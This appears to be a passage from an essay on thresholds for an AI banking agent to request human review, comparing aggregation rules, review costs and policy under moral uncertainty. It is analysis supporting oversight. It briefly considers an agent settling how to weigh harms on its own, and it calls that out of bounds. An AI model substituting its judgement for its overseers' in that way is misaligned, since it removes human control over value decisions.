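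When reviewers are scarce, an hour of their time is worth more than their wages, because they could spend it on something else. Microsoft has argued, in a response to a US government consultation, that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions for human review. To choose among those, the bank should compare the benefit of each review with the time it takes. At $100 an hour, the three reviews take one, ten and 100 hours. Under the linear rule, an hour spent on the technical change is worth $50,000, an hour on the fraud rule $2,160 and an hour on the single freeze $43, so the reviewer should start with the technical change.

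With an exponent of 0.9, the delay would count as about 46 freezes and the fraud rule as about 63. The delay would still come first in the review queue despite its lower stakes, because reviewing it takes a tenth of the time.

### Do review costs justify a flatter curve?

Somebody could accept that harms add up in full and still want a sublinear trigger, because human attention is expensive. Whether this works depends on how the cost of a review grows with the number of people affected. Suppose it is c₀·n^γ, where c₀ is the cost for one person. Under the linear rule, a review is worthwhile when

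r·p·h·n > c₀·n^γ

Dividing both sides by n^γ gives

r·p·h·n^(1−γ) > c₀

The trigger therefore scales as if the stakes grew with the headcount raised to the power 1 − γ. If the cost of review rises with the square root of the headcount, a square-root trigger is right even though the moral stakes rise linearly.

Some reviews do cost more as an action affects more people. The bank might require a senior manager to review large batches, and a manager's time may cost ten times as much as an analyst's. If the cost of review rises tenfold each time the number of people affected rises a thousandfold, γ is a third and the trigger's exponent is about 0.67.

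But the most useful checks on large actions often take the same effort at any size. If 1 per cent of the accounts in a batch are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, whether the batch contains 100,000 accounts or ten million. To test the fraud rule, an analyst could run it on past transactions and review a random sample of the accounts it would have frozen. If 2 per cent of those freezes were wrong, a sample of about 150 would have the same 95 per cent chance of including a mistake. When the review effort is constant, γ is zero and the linear trigger stays linear.

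A shortage of reviewers doesn't by itself justify a flatter curve either. Suppose the agent proposes 100 batches that differ only in size, and the bank has time to review ten. Every rule that rises with headcount selects the ten largest. A sublinear rule selects different batches only when the harm per person or the chance of error also varies. It then favours severe harms to a few people over mild harms to many, which is a moral judgement unrelated to the number of reviewers. If the linear rule produces too many requests, the bank can raise the threshold without flattening the curve.

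Recording the burden of review separately is also clearer. A bank that flattened its stakes function because reviews were slow might keep the flatter curve after better software made them fast. If it also subtracted the greater burden of large reviews, it would count that burden twice.

Review may also become less effective as actions grow, because a complicated change to ten million accounts is harder to understand than a change to one. If r shrinks as the headcount rises, the trigger should rise more slowly. But it would be strange to make the agent less inclined to ask about its most complicated actions. The bank could instead give the reviewer more time, or have the agent split the change into smaller parts that somebody can check.

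### Asking when any credible view would

If the bank doesn't know which view of aggregation is right, it could cautiously have the agent ask whenever any credible view would require it. The agent would then ask about both the technical change and the fraud rule. The linear and superlinear rules require it to ask about both, while the square-root rule and limited aggregation require it to ask only about the fraud rule.

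The best argument for this policy is that a needless review usually costs much less than a missed one. Reviewing the technical change is worth $500,000 on average if the linear rule is right, and wastes $1,000 of the bank's money if limited aggregation is right. Someone who gave the linear rule only a 1 per cent chance of being right would still expect a $5,000 benefit from asking. The break-even probability is 0.2 per cent for the technical change and about 4.6 per cent for the fraud rule.

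The policy requires many human checks when a credible view applies to routine actions. Some people think that nobody should lose their only account without a human decision, whatever the consequences. This reasonable view would require a check on the single freeze and on each of the fraud rule's 5,000 freezes. If those requests exhausted the reviewers, r would fall for everything else, and following the strictest view on small actions would make oversight of large ones worse. Any estimate of the downsides of asking has to include this effect.

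It also makes the policy depend on which views count as credible. A superlinear rule with a high enough exponent could justify reviewing almost any large batch, however harmless. The bank might instead average the views, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. But if it gave the superlinear rule a 5 per cent chance, that least likely view would effectively decide the result. That rule alone would add about 36,600 monthly freezes to the average for the one-minute delay, which would count as only 231 freezes if the linear rule were certain.

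This happens because the table gives one person's freeze the same weight under every rule, so the rules differ only for larger groups. We could just as well give the ten-million-person delay the same weight under the linear and superlinear rules. The superlinear rule would then give the single freeze about a three-thousandth of the weight it has under the linear rule. The rules themselves don't determine which assumption to use.

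Counting votes avoids the problem. If the bank gives the linear rule a 40 per cent chance of being right, the superlinear rule 5 per cent, limited aggregation 40 per cent and the ex ante view 15 per cent, views with a combined weight of 85 per cent support reviewing the fraud rule. Only 45 per cent support reviewing the technical change, so the agent wouldn't ask about it. But a vote doesn't account for how much is at stake. Here, skipping the review would save $1,000 but carry a 45 per cent chance of forgoing a benefit worth at least $500,000.

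When a review takes little time, it is therefore better for the agent to ask for one whenever any credible view would require it than to decide by a vote among the views. This rule needs an exception for cases where waiting would seriously hurt somebody, such as a theft in progress. The agent could then freeze the account for an hour and ask for a review during that hour, which protects the customer's money without committing to a month's freeze.

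A fraud analyst who gets such a request can check the facts, but probably knows no more than the agent about whether ten million lost minutes outweigh 100 lost months. The agent shouldn't settle that question alone. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Model Spec that warns against models substituting their own judgement for people's, and an agent that decided for the bank how to weigh these harms would be doing that. The answer also shouldn't depend on which analyst is on duty. The bank's leadership could decide in advance, after hearing from customers, which harms to add up and how much weight to give a month without money. The analyst would then only have to establish how many people the action would affect, how badly, and whether there is a less harmful way to do it.
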